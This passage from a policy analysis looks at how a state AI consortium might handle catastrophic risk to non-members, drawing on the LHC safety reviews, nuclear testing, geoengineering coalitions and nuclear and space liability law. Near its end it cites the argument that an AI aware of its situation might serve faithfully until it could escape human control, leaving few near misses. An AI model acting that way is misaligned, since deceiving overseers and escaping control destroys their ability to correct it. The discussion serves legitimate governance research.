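A consortium that reached a dangerous threshold would have to decide whether to continue its project when doing so might kill people who had no part in it. States have made similar decisions about particle colliders and nuclear tests, and economists have modeled how states might decide about technology for cooling the planet.

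### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, may be the existing body most like an AI consortium. In 2008 it had 20 member states, each with one vote on a Council that takes most decisions by simple majority. Its Large Hadron Collider (LHC) smashes protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine. A few critics feared that the collisions would create microscopic black holes that would slowly consume the Earth, or "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary atoms into more strangelets.

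CERN's member states had little reason to endanger other countries for their own benefit. Their own people would have died too if the collider's critics had been right, and anyone, member or not, could use the knowledge it produced. The conflict of interest was between particle physicists, whose careers depended on the machine, and everyone else.

Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, a legal history of the dispute, describes how the argument for safety kept changing. In 1999, reviewers for Brookhaven National Laboratory, which was about to open RHIC, a smaller collider than the LHC, said that no foreseeable machine could make a black hole. Two years later, physicists calculated that if space has hidden extra dimensions, the LHC might make one every second. CERN asked six scientists, one of them its own employee, to investigate. They answered in 2003 that any black hole would evaporate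 at once, by a process that Stephen Hawking had predicted in 1974. But nobody has observed this process, and in 2004 William Unruh, a physicist whose work had helped establish the theory, co-wrote a paper calling its reality "an open question".

CERN then commissioned a second review from five physicists, four of whom it employed. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) rely mainly on cosmic rays, particles from space that strike the Earth with at least as much energy as an LHC collision. Over 3 × 10^22 of them have hit the planet since it formed. The LHC's two main detectors expected about 10^17 collisions each, so cosmic rays have already produced as many collisions on Earth as about a hundred thousand LHC programs would.

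The comparison isn't exact, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might fly through the Earth. The LHC's beams meet head-on, so a black hole made there could be slow enough to stay inside the Earth. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the review, therefore looked for stars dense enough to stop a fast black hole. They found eight white dwarfs that black holes made by cosmic rays should have destroyed long ago if such black holes were dangerous.

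### How small does the risk have to be?

CERN's physicists never published a probability of disaster, although *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once mentioned a figure below 10^-40 in a talk. Figures were published for RHIC, and the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent used them to ask what risk would be acceptable.

One group calculated that running the RHIC collider for ten years carried at most a 1 in 50 million chance of destroying the Earth, and called that safe. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) points out that with six billion people alive, this limit allows for up to 120 expected deaths. Nobody would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The first version of Brookhaven's own review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, said that even a limit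 of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, Brookhaven's reviewers withdrew the phrase and said they weren't trying to decide what risk was acceptable. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never asked the government to renew its approval, which had relied partly on the first version.

Kent derived a stricter standard from British rules on nuclear waste, which set the highest tolerable risk at a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people. Killing everyone would be about a billion times worse, so the equivalent limit is 10^-15 a year, or 10^-22 if future generations count. These figures are the level of safety a laboratory should have to demonstrate. Kent thought the real risk might well be zero, and accepted that the benefits of research could justify a looser limit. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) also notes that agencies sometimes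 accept considerably higher risks when the benefits seem to outweigh them.

Kent's more lasting complaint is that physicists chosen by the laboratories decided what risk the world should bear, and did so after the machines were designed. He wanted a limit on that risk agreed in advance and the evidence debated by experts with no stake in the experiment.

A very low estimate can also be wrong because the argument behind it is wrong. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) write the full probability of a catastrophe as

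(risk if the argument is sound) × (chance it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed) × (chance it is flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be 1 in 1,000. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 isn't pessimistic, since one study estimates that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if they checked them all closely. RHIC had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that its safety case ignored a selection effect. We could only observe a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

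Ord and colleagues apply this to the LHC. Even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15 percent to keep expected deaths below 1,000. They think nobody could assume it is that low without further argument. This seems too harsh, because a mistake in a safety argument doesn't create a danger. Several speculative theories would also have to be true for a disaster to happen, and when Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the RHIC argument, they still put the risk below one in a trillion a year. But the general point is sound, and Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for answering it with several layers of argument that would all have to fail.

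An AI consortium would have more trouble with this than CERN did. Suppose its engineers report a 0.1 percent risk, but there is a 10 percent chance that their safety case is wrong, in which case the risk is 15 percent. The total risk is then about 1.6 percent. In the running example, that exceeds the 1.4 percent acceptable when future people count fully and gain nothing from success, although the reported risk is far below that limit. The consortium would also have no natural evidence comparable to the cosmic rays that CERN could cite.

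### What CERN did well and badly

CERN took an unlikely danger seriously enough to commission two reviews, and it published both. When the evaporation argument began to look weaker, CERN's physicists worked out what would happen if that argument were wrong. The CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* records that five outside scientists on the committee checked the second review. They also warned that the white dwarf argument would need more work before anyone used it to defend a much more powerful collider.

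But CERN chose all the reviewers and did not decide beforehand how much risk was acceptable, and the assurances grew stronger at each step up the hierarchy. Giddings and Mangano had found no risk "of any significance". The review by Ellis and colleagues strengthened this to "no conceivable danger", and the CERN Scientific Policy Committee called the result a "proof". Shortly before the first beam, CERN (2008) quoted its director general as saying that any suggestion of risk was "pure fiction".

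CERN also had no team whose job was to argue the other side, though Ord and colleagues recommend one. Volunteers did it instead, including Rainer Plaga, a German astrophysicist who raised two objections and suggested increasing the collider's energy gradually. Johnson says that Giddings and Mangano answered one objection within 19 days and never mentioned the other. CERN did start at half the planned energy, but only because an electrical fault had torn part of the machine from the floor. There is no sign that either safety review delayed anything.

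Outsiders had nowhere else to take their case. A Swiss court dismissed a lawsuit because CERN has legal immunity. A judge in Hawaii found that the court lacked jurisdiction, while remarking that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists". The European Court of Human Rights sent a short e-mail refusing to intervene and gave no reasons.

A German woman living in Zurich asked the German government to use its CERN membership to limit the collider's energy. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG, 2010) said that a scientific project may go ahead only if the state of science practically excludes an apocalyptic disaster. If experts are discussing a comprehensible way it could happen, or can't fully rule one out, a state that is taking part must stop. But the court rejected her complaint because, as *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) reports, she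 was "unable to give a coherent account" of how the disaster would happen. A regional court later turned her down again, relying on CERN's own two reports, according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*.

If a court applied the German principle to an AI consortium, Germany might have to vote against going ahead or leave the consortium. Many AI specialists do think a catastrophe is possible, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the probabilities they give are "very far from tiny". But the BVerfG also said that judges shouldn't replace a government's scientific assessment with their own, so a German government that believed the consortium's engineers might still win the case.

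### Nuclear tests

With nuclear tests, the danger was real, and governments largely chose who would be exposed to it.

| Country | Main sites of atmospheric tests | People nearby | Last atmospheric test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nevada, Marshall Islands | US citizens; islanders under US administration | 1962 |
| Soviet Union | Kazakhstan, the Arctic | Soviet citizens, many of them Kazakhs | 1962 |
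| United Kingdom | Australia, central Pacific | Aboriginal Australians, Pacific islanders | 1958 |
| France | Algeria, French Polynesia | Algerians, Polynesians | 1974 |
| China | Xinjiang | Chinese citizens, many of them Uyghurs | 1980 |

Even a government that counted everyone equally would test where few people live, so choosing a remote site doesn't by itself show indifference. The United States' treatment of the people who lived near its Pacific test site is better evidence.

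On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it governed on behalf of the United Nations. In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) explains that the designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would stay inert. The largest atmospheric test in Nevada was about 200 times smaller than Castle Bravo.

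The miscalculation was honest, but the decisions around it were less excusable. The navy had moved the people of nearby Rongelap to safety before two far smaller explosions in 1946. In 1954 it left them at home, and the commander went ahead with the test although forecasters had warned overnight that the winds were becoming less favorable. Radioactive ash fell on Rongelap for hours. The military evacuated 28 American servicemen from a neighboring atoll the next day and the islanders the day after that. The fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose radio operator died that September.

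The Marshallese petitioned the United Nations to stop American nuclear tests in their islands. Its Trusteeship Council asked the United States to take better precautions. The United States enlarged the danger zone and continued testing until 1958, by which time it had set off 67 explosions there. Under a 1986 settlement, it paid $150 million into a compensation fund. A tribunal later awarded the islanders more than $2 billion, but the fund ran out with most of that unpaid. A separate American program for its own uranium miners, test workers and people downwind of the Nevada tests had paid about $2.6 billion by 2024. The United States has also given the islands other aid, including money for the affected atolls, so the two sums don't include everything each group received.

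American citizens weren't well protected either. Officials assured people near the Nevada site that they were safe, while radioactive iodine spread across the country and got into milk. The National Cancer Institute estimated that the iodine would cause roughly 49,000 thyroid cancers in the United States (range 11,000 to 212,000). It estimated about 170 cancers of all kinds in the Marshall Islands, but among only about 25,000 people, so the average islander's risk was about 20 times as high as the average American's.

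Worldwide protests after the Castle Bravo test helped bring about a pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961, but the Partial Test Ban Treaty came only after fallout had become a domestic issue in the United States. Within weeks of Castle Bravo, India's prime minister called for a halt to testing, and tens of millions of Japanese signed petitions. In the United States, scientists in St. Louis found rising levels of radioactive strontium in children's baby teeth, and in November 1961 tens of thousands of women marched against the tests. When President Kennedy asked the public to support the treaty in 1963, he talked about children with leukemia and said that even one deformed baby should matter, including one "born long after we are gone".

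Kennedy also had strategic reasons, such as easing tension after the Cuban missile crisis and making it harder for other countries to get the bomb. And the treaty didn't require much sacrifice. It banned tests in the air, underwater and in space but allowed them underground, and the United States conducted more tests after signing it than before. Outsiders benefited because the fallout that reached Nebraska also reached them. If all of it had stayed in the Pacific, Kennedy would have had much less reason to give that speech.

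France is a better test of outsiders' influence, since its fallout landed far from Paris. It refused to sign the treaty and began atmospheric tests in French Polynesia in 1966. French citizenship did little to protect the Polynesians. Australia and New Zealand sued in 1973, and the International Court of Justice told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on them while the case was pending. France denied that the court had jurisdiction and carried out two more series of tests. New Zealand sent a frigate into the test zone with a cabinet minister aboard, and Peru broke off diplomatic relations with France.

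In 1974 France announced that it would move its nuclear tests underground, and the court ruled that this promise was binding and left nothing to decide. Foreign pressure almost certainly contributed, since there was little domestic harm to explain the change. But France had by then prepared to test underground, so it could end the fallout without giving up its weapons, and it continued testing in Polynesia until 1996.

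The arms race made these governments willing to take risks they might have refused in peacetime, which limits what we can infer about a consortium with no rival. Kent cites an interview in which Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime bomb project, reportedly said he would have gone ahead with the first test unless the chance of destroying the world exceeded three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive, that risk amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Hans Bethe, one of the project's leading physicists, believed Compton had made the number up.

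But rivalry doesn't explain why the United States left the people of Rongelap downwind of its hydrogen bomb tests, though it may explain the tests themselves. Moving the 80 or so islanders for a few weeks would have cost almost nothing and would not have delayed the tests. A consortium that faced no competition could still neglect precautions that take little money or time, such as warning neighboring countries before a risky trial or sharing a vaccine with them first.

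### Coalitions to cool the planet

Solar geoengineering means reflecting a little sunlight back into space, for example with a haze of fine particles in the upper atmosphere, to offset some global warming. No state has done it on a large scale, so the evidence here comes from models. But the decision resembles an AI consortium's, because a few states would choose how much sunlight to reflect and everyone would have to live with the result.

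In *Strategic incentives for climate geoengineering coalitions to exclude broad participation* (2013), Ricke, Moreno-Cruz and Caldeira use climate simulations to estimate how much cooling each region would want. They then ask which coalitions would form if a group needed a certain amount of power to impose its choice. Each member wants partners whose ideal climate is close to its own. Once the group is strong enough to act, a newcomer with different preferences would pull the amount of cooling away from what existing members want. So the coalition stays as small as it can and excludes others, even those that ask to join. With emissions cuts, by contrast, the usual difficulty is getting countries to take part at all.

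In an invented example of this effect, five equally powerful regions want 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 degrees of cooling, and any three can impose their choice. A coalition picks the average of what its members want, and each region's loss is the square of the difference between that average and the cooling it wanted.

| Who decides | Cooling chosen | Loss to the first three regions | Loss to the other two |
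|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cools | 0 | 2.00 | 3.40 |
| The first three | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| The first four | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| All five | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The first three regions do best when they decide alone, although the world as a whole does best when all five decide. But even the excluded regions are far better off than with no cooling. A later reply, *Halving warming with idealized solar geoengineering moderates key climate hazards* (2019), makes a similar point. Irvine and colleagues simulated enough cooling to halve the warming and found that it worsened water shortages or extreme rainfall on less than 0.4 percent of ice-free land. If that is right, exclusion is unfair but does limited damage, though a region that wanted no cooling at all would disagree.

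Others doubt that a coalition would be in charge. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in a 2015 paper that geoengineering is so cheap that the country wanting the most cooling could do it alone, a problem he called "free driving". He proposed requiring a supermajority vote for any increase in cooling. In a laboratory game reported in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Abatayo and colleagues, 2020), players did cool too much, and letting them undo each other's cooling led to heavy losses for the group. *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering* (Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz, 2019) is a little more hopeful. In its model, the ability to reverse the cooling can lead to a damaging clash, but it can also give excluded countries enough leverage to get a joint agreement or a moratorium.

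### Would an AI consortium keep cautious states out?

The same incentive applies to an AI consortium, where the shared setting is the level of risk it accepts. In the running example, the ten members would accept an extinction risk of up to 33 percent. Suppose they gave an equal say to ten outsiders who would still gain only 1 unit each from success. The enlarged group would stand to gain 60 units and lose 200, so it would refuse any risk above 23 percent. If the actual risk were 30 percent, the original ten could expect to gain 5 units by going ahead, but the newcomers would stop them, so selfish members would rather not invite them.

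They would have a further reason that doesn't arise with the climate. Another country can benefit from cooling at no extra cost, but each extra shareholder takes part of the profits. If the 60 units were split equally among the twenty, the original members' gain would fall from 50 to 30.

The model therefore predicts a consortium just large enough to control the technology. MacAskill's nine founders seem to roughly fit this prediction, though he would let others join later. The few outside states able to threaten the consortium would have some leverage, just as a country that can undo the cooling does.

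Unlike a climate coalition, though, an AI consortium could change what outsiders want by sharing its gains with them. A hot country will prefer more cooling than a cold one no matter what anyone pays it. In the example, outsiders with an equal share of the gains would accept the same risk as members, so giving them a vote would no longer change the decision. Members would then have less reason to exclude them, but would first have to give up part of their own gains.

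A coalition could also correct a bad choice about cooling the climate more easily than one about AI. If it cooled too much, it could gradually spray less, and most of the haze would fall out of the air within a few years. If an AI consortium misjudged the risk of extinction and humanity died out, the people it had left out couldn't renegotiate afterward.

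## Would liability make a consortium pay for harm to outsiders?

Outsiders who survived a disaster could try to make the consortium pay for it. Liability, the legal duty to compensate people for harm one has caused, gives an injurer a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the damages the victims might win, even if the injurer doesn't care about them. It might therefore restrain a consortium whose members gave almost no weight to outsiders.

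### How damages change the members' choice

In the earlier example of a disaster that falls mostly on outsiders, the ten members lose 10 units in total and the ninety outsiders lose 900. Success would give the members 50 units and the outsiders 90. The table shows what members would accept if the consortium had to pay for part of the outsiders' loss and each unit it paid cost its members one unit.

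| Share of outsiders' loss the consortium pays | Members' total loss | Risk members accept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 83% |
| 1% | 19 | 72% |
| 10% | 100 | 33% |
| 35% | 325 | 13% |
| All | 910 | 5% |

The acceptable risk is 13 percent when everyone counts, so capping liability at a tenth of the outsiders' loss closes most of the gap. Full liability makes the members too cautious, because the consortium pays for all of the outsiders' losses but receives none of their gains. At a risk of 10 percent, going ahead would be worth 35 units to the hundred people together but minus 46 to the members. In this example, the best rule would make the consortium pay about a third of the damage, but nobody writing a real treaty would know the gains and losses well enough to calculate that share.

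Compensation can also be cheap when the victims are poor. If a dollar's value is inversely proportional to income, it does 17 times as much good for someone earning $5,000 as for an American earning $85,000. American members could then make up for the outsiders' loss of 900 units by giving up about 53 of their own, and would accept a risk of up to 44 percent. Accepting that risk would be reasonable if the money restored what the victims had lost, but money can't restore what people lose when they die.

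Liability stops working when the damage is more than the injurer can pay, which lawyers call being judgment-proof. A company worth $5 billion can't lose more than that, so it has no more financial reason to prevent $500 billion of damage than $50 billion. States can pay much more. MacAskill's nine founders have a combined national income of roughly $50 trillion a year. But a disaster that killed 1 percent of outsiders would kill about 75 million people. At $10 million a life, the damages would equal 15 years of the founders' income, and even at $1 million a life they would equal a year and a half of it.

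After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue or to pay damages. The threat of a lawsuit would therefore not change the members' 33 percent limit for extinction risk.

### How nuclear law divides the cost

Nuclear power is a useful precedent because an accident can cost far more than the plant's owner can pay. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. In the 1950s, companies hesitated to build reactors because one accident might bankrupt them, and the public wanted to know who would pay for the damage. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006) describes the bargain that governments reached.

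The operator of a nuclear plant accepts strict liability, so victims have to prove only that the accident harmed them, not that anyone was careless. The law also directs all claims to the operator, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident, so suppliers don't need their own insurance. The operator must carry insurance or some other guarantee. In return, most countries cap what it owes. Insurers have usually covered only claims brought within ten years, although some cancers take longer to appear.

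Western European states wrote these principles into the Paris Convention in 1960, and the Vienna Convention offered similar terms to the rest of the world in 1963. Both send claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. *International Regime of Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* (1998) notes that both also forbid discrimination between victims by nationality or residence.

Since 2022, the revised Paris Convention has required nuclear operators to cover at least €700 million. Under a companion treaty signed in Brussels, the operator's government brings the total to €1.2 billion, and all the member states together add another €300 million. The original Vienna Convention let a country cap liability as low as $5 million, measured in gold at the 1963 price. The revised version raised that minimum to about $410 million.

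The *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage*, in force since 2015, has the same national minimum and adds a shared fund. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) puts the fund at 117.9 million special drawing rights (an international unit of account), or about $160 million. The convention reserves half of the fund for victims outside the country where the accident happened.

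The United States belongs to that convention but has a much larger scheme at home, created by the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurance covers the first $500 million. After that, the operators of large reactors contribute up to $158 million per reactor, plus a 5 percent surcharge if needed. With 94 reactors, the total comes to $16.1 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that operators pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so victims might wait more than six years for all the money. Congress would decide whether to pay anything above that total.

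Some countries' nuclear liability laws promise less to foreigners. Finland's nuclear operators have unlimited liability for damage in Finland but owe at most €1.2 billion for damage abroad. Sweden extends unlimited liability to its Nordic neighbors and to countries without nuclear plants, and treats other countries as they would treat Sweden. For the US Department of Energy's nuclear work, the liability limit is $16.59 billion inside the United States and $2 billion outside it. A consortium's members could easily write a similar distinction into their treaty.

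### How much of an accident would the money cover?

The 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant will cost about ¥23.4 trillion ($150 billion), according to Guava News' *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Estimated to Cost ¥23.4 Trillion* (2026). The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, cost "hundreds of billions of dollars" over the next two decades, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and the IAEA. The table uses the low end of that range, $200 billion, for Chernobyl and converts currencies at approximate exchange rates.

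| Scheme | Money assured for one accident | Share of Fukushima's cost | Share of Chernobyl's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Price-Anderson Act | $16.1 billion | 11% | 8% |
| Paris and Brussels conventions | €1.5 billion | 1% | 0.9% |
| Japan's compulsory security | ¥120 billion | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Supplementary Compensation minimum, with shared fund | $570 million | 0.4% | 0.3% |

These shares somewhat understate the schemes' coverage, because they count the cost of dismantling the wrecked plant, which the schemes aren't meant to pay for. TEPCO, which owns Fukushima Daiichi, expects to pay ¥13.67 trillion in compensation, according to Japan IR (2026). The American scheme would cover 18 percent of that and the Paris and Brussels conventions 2 percent. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American limit would be $47.8 billion for an accident involving three reactors, as at Fukushima,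 which would cover over half of the compensation.

In the running example, paying 1 percent of the outsiders' loss would lower the members' limit only from 83 to 72 percent. Paying 11 percent would lower it to 31 percent. So an AI treaty modeled on the American scheme could restrain members considerably if its money covered a similar share of the damage.

Japan doesn't cap liability, but TEPCO couldn't pay what it owed. Unlimited liability helped the victims because the government provided the money. By March 2026, according to Japan IR, TEPCO had received ¥188.9 billion in compensation payments and about 60 times as much from a corporation that the Japanese state set up to keep it solvent.

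After the Fukushima accident, the people who made the decisions mostly didn't have to pay for the harm. *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* (2026) reports that the Tokyo High Court overturned a ¥13 trillion judgment against four former TEPCO executives in June 2025, finding that they couldn't reasonably have predicted the tsunami. In cases brought by evacuees, high courts ordered TEPCO to pay damages but ruled that the government wasn't liable, and the Supreme Court dismissed the appeals in January 2026. Even if a consortium paid in full, its board members might pay nothing themselves.

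### What foreign victims got after Chernobyl

At the time of the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet Union had joined neither the Paris nor the Vienna Convention and had no nuclear liability law of its own. In May 1986, international lawyers told the Los Angeles Times (*Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say*) that other countries had little chance of recovering damages, though the Soviets might pay to improve their image. The Soviet Union did not pay, and no government brought a formal claim.

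Chernobyl's victims abroad depended on their own governments for compensation. Germany had spent about €238 million by 2010, including €424,650 paid the previous year to hunters whose game was too radioactive to sell (The Local, 2010, *Germany still paying for Chernobyl fallout*). The British government had paid Welsh farmers almost £9 million by 1998 (Brady, 1998, *Chernobyl compensation for Welsh farmers nears £9m*).

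In the *Radiation Contamination Claim Case* (1991), an Austrian resident sued the Soviet Union in Austria for damage to health. The case raised the questions of whether an Austrian court could hear the claim and whether the Soviet embassy and cultural institute were immune from seizure. Even if a claimant wins such a case, the defendant may have no property that a court is allowed to seize.

Joining the Vienna Convention might not have helped much, since the Soviet Union could have capped liability at the $5 million minimum. The Soviet Union paid foreign victims nothing, like the injurer in the first row of the running example's table.

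### Are the caps a subsidy?

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call its cap an unjustified subsidy, because nuclear companies don't have to insure against the full cost of an accident. Supporters reply that ordinary lawsuits might pay victims less, or pay them later. Suppose a utility worth $5 billion causes $150 billion of damage. Without a cap or compulsory insurance, its victims could collect at most $5 billion. Under Price-Anderson, which has both, they could collect about $16 billion.

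But the scheme gives a careless operator little financial reason to prevent the damage. Its insurer pays the first $500 million, and the operator then owes the same contribution as every other reactor owner, at most $166 million for each reactor. The operator also loses its own plant, which is a strong reason to avoid accidents, but it would have that reason without the cap too. So Price-Anderson may help victims and still subsidize risk. Neither effect has had a real test, since no American accident has used up even the first layer of insurance. The costliest, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to payments of about $71 million.

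The argument that victims lose little from a cap is much weaker for a consortium of rich states. A utility couldn't pay $150 billion even without a cap, but the nine founding states in MacAskill's proposal could pay it with about a day's combined national income. If they capped their liability at $16 billion, victims would lose compensation that the states could have paid.

### The uncapped rule for space

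States have accepted unlimited liability for objects they launch into space. Terekhov (1992), in *International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects with Nuclear Power Sources*, traces the principle to a 1963 declaration of the UN General Assembly. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state must pay for any damage its spacecraft causes on the ground, even if it was not careless. The victims' government claims directly from the launching government, so nobody has to persuade a foreign court to hear the case.

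The convention also covers joint projects. If two states launch something together, the victims' government can claim the whole sum from either one. If an international organization has accepted the convention's rules and fails to pay within six months, the victims' government can claim the money from the organization's member states.

In 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million. The Soviet Union paid nothing to foreign victims of the 1986 Chernobyl accident. It had joined the convention on liability for damage caused by space objects, but neither of the conventions on liability for nuclear accidents.

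States can accept uncapped liability more easily when they expect to pay little, and falling satellites have rarely done much damage. The space liability convention therefore doesn't show that states would accept the same rule for a technology that might kill millions. The convention also has no court that can force payment. If the governments can't settle, a claims commission rules on the dispute, but its ruling is only a recommendation unless both governments have agreed to be bound by it.

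### Insuring the consortium

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes applying the liability rules for nuclear power to companies that develop frontier AI. They would have strict, exclusive and capped liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or could easily have caused catastrophic losses, and would have to insure themselves against it. Insurance would guarantee some payment to victims. The developers who go furthest may also be those who most underestimate the danger. Liability alone doesn't solve this problem, but insurance would help because developers would have to pay premiums now for a cost they might otherwise dismiss.

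Insurers can also make their customers safer. American nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants. When one utility ignored warnings from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, the institute took them to the utility's board and the regulator, and two of the utility's top executives lost their jobs. Trout thinks AI insurers would behave similarly, because they would have to pool their money and so wouldn't compete by offering laxer terms.

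This would be harder to arrange for a sole developer. About 96 percent of the Price-Anderson money would come from reactors other than the one that had the accident. A consortium that banned rival projects would have no other developers to share the cost, and private insurers provide only $500 million even for a nuclear site. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that governments should cover AI losses beyond what private companies can bear, and impose security requirements or charge premiums in return. But the governments setting a consortium's security requirements would also own the project.

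Trout defends the cap partly by arguing that raising it far above $200 billion or so would lead developers to do less rather than take more care. That may be a good reason to limit liability for ordinary AI products, but at a dangerous threshold, doing less means pausing, which outsiders might want the consortium to do.

### Paying for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He therefore proposes making developers pay before such a disaster happens. When an AI causes a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer had taken.

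Suppose a launch has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, which would do outsiders 900 units of harm, and a 10 percent chance of a near miss. The expected harm to outsiders from extinction is 9 units. If the consortium has to pay 90 units after a near miss, its expected bill is also 9 units, so it has the right incentive without having to pay 900. But if a near miss is no more likely than extinction, the damages have to be at least 900 units, which the consortium probably can't pay. If extinction would come without any warning, there would be no near miss to charge for, and the method would give the consortium no incentive.

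Weil acknowledges this limit in a post for the Institute for Law & AI. In an essay for Noema, he writes that an AI that understood its situation might serve people faithfully until it had a chance to escape their control. The most dangerous systems could therefore produce the fewest near misses.

Developers might also prevent embarrassing accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. A reply in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* concedes this and proposes basing the damages on how much preventing the accident would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that courts could estimate this reliably. Trout adds that damages this large might violate the US Constitution and that developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

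Secrecy would make the problem worse for a consortium. Weil's method depends on someone outside the project learning about a near miss. A company's customers and competitors may notice one, but a consortium's members could classify the incident on national security grounds.

### Charging for the risk in advance

Trout instead proposes a fee that developers would pay before each large training run, based on the estimated risk of an uninsurable disaster. An important advantage over damages is that the fee would be collected before any disaster, so it wouldn't depend on anyone surviving one.

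In the running example, suppose the consortium had to pay outsiders a fee equal to their expected loss from extinction before launching. Members would refuse any risk above 5 percent, compared with 33 percent without the fee. At that limit, the fee would be about 43 units, which is far easier to pay than 900. If outsiders' expected gains were subtracted from the fee, the limit would be 12 percent, the same as when everyone counts.

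The consortium would want a low estimate of the risk. Trout proposes surveying experts and rewarding their answers with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert estimates the risk and predicts what the others will say, and earns more for an answer that is more common than the group predicted. An expert who expects most of the others to be honest earns the most by answering honestly. Trout would also exclude a developer's own answer when setting its fee, so the developer gains nothing directly from understating the risk. If there were several developers, each could even raise its rivals' fees by reporting high risks. A consortium that was the only developer would have no rivals with this incentive, so the survey would depend on experts whom the consortium didn't employ.

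Someone outside the consortium would also have to collect the money. In Trout's proposal, a government charges private companies, but if the consortium's members paid the fee to themselves, it would change nothing. Governments normally have a financial reason to charge for insurance, since they will have to help after a disaster. Trout points out in a footnote that this reason doesn't apply to extinction, because a government couldn't pay for it any more than a company could.

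### Who could sue a group of states?

National courts usually refuse to judge the official acts of foreign states, and the treaties that create international organizations often make them immune from lawsuits. CERN's immunity ended the Swiss lawsuit over its collider. In 2010, UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, starting an epidemic that killed about 10,000 people. American courts dismissed the victims' claims because the UN was immune. The UN later apologized and promised a $400 million program, but raised only a small part of the money.

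Immunity has limits, especially for commercial activity. Indian villagers sued the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank, in the United States over a power plant it had financed, which they blamed for damaging their land and fisheries. In 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled that the corporation could be sued on the same terms as a foreign government. Lower courts then dismissed the case because the harmful activity had taken place in India. A consortium that sold AI services might also lose some of its immunity, but victims would still have to connect their harm to a sale in the country where they sued.

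Suing a consortium's member states might not work either. Governments used the International Tin Council to prop up the price of tin. After it ran out of money in 1985, Britain's highest court ruled that creditors couldn't make the members pay its debts. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states, and only with their consent. France refused to recognize the court's authority over French nuclear tests in the Pacific. Van Dyke argues that customary international law already requires states to compensate for nuclear injuries, but accepts that nobody has settled how to enforce this duty.

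An unreliable right to sue deters the consortium no more than a low cap on damages would. If outsiders had a one-in-ten chance of collecting full damages, the consortium would pay the same on average as under a cap set at a tenth of the outsiders' loss, and its members would again accept a risk of up to 33 percent.

The consortium's founding treaty could fix much of this. The Paris and Vienna conventions already stop states from claiming immunity in the lawsuits they cover, except when a court tries to seize property. An AI treaty could add the space convention's rule that members pay if their organization doesn't, and require them to deposit money in advance with someone they don't control.

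Selfish members would probably accept liability only if they got something valuable in return, such as outsiders' promises not to build a rival project. In the running example, at a 20 percent risk of the disaster that mostly hits outsiders, members expect to gain 38 units without liability and 20 with liability capped at a tenth, so they would give up almost half of their expected gain by agreeing to it.

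## Would a voice for non-members change decisions to scale up?

With a vote, outsiders could stop a dangerous step beforehand, whereas a treaty that made the consortium liable would only compensate them after a disaster. The main proposals give outsiders little or no vote, and some don't specify how members would decide.

### Who decides under the current proposals

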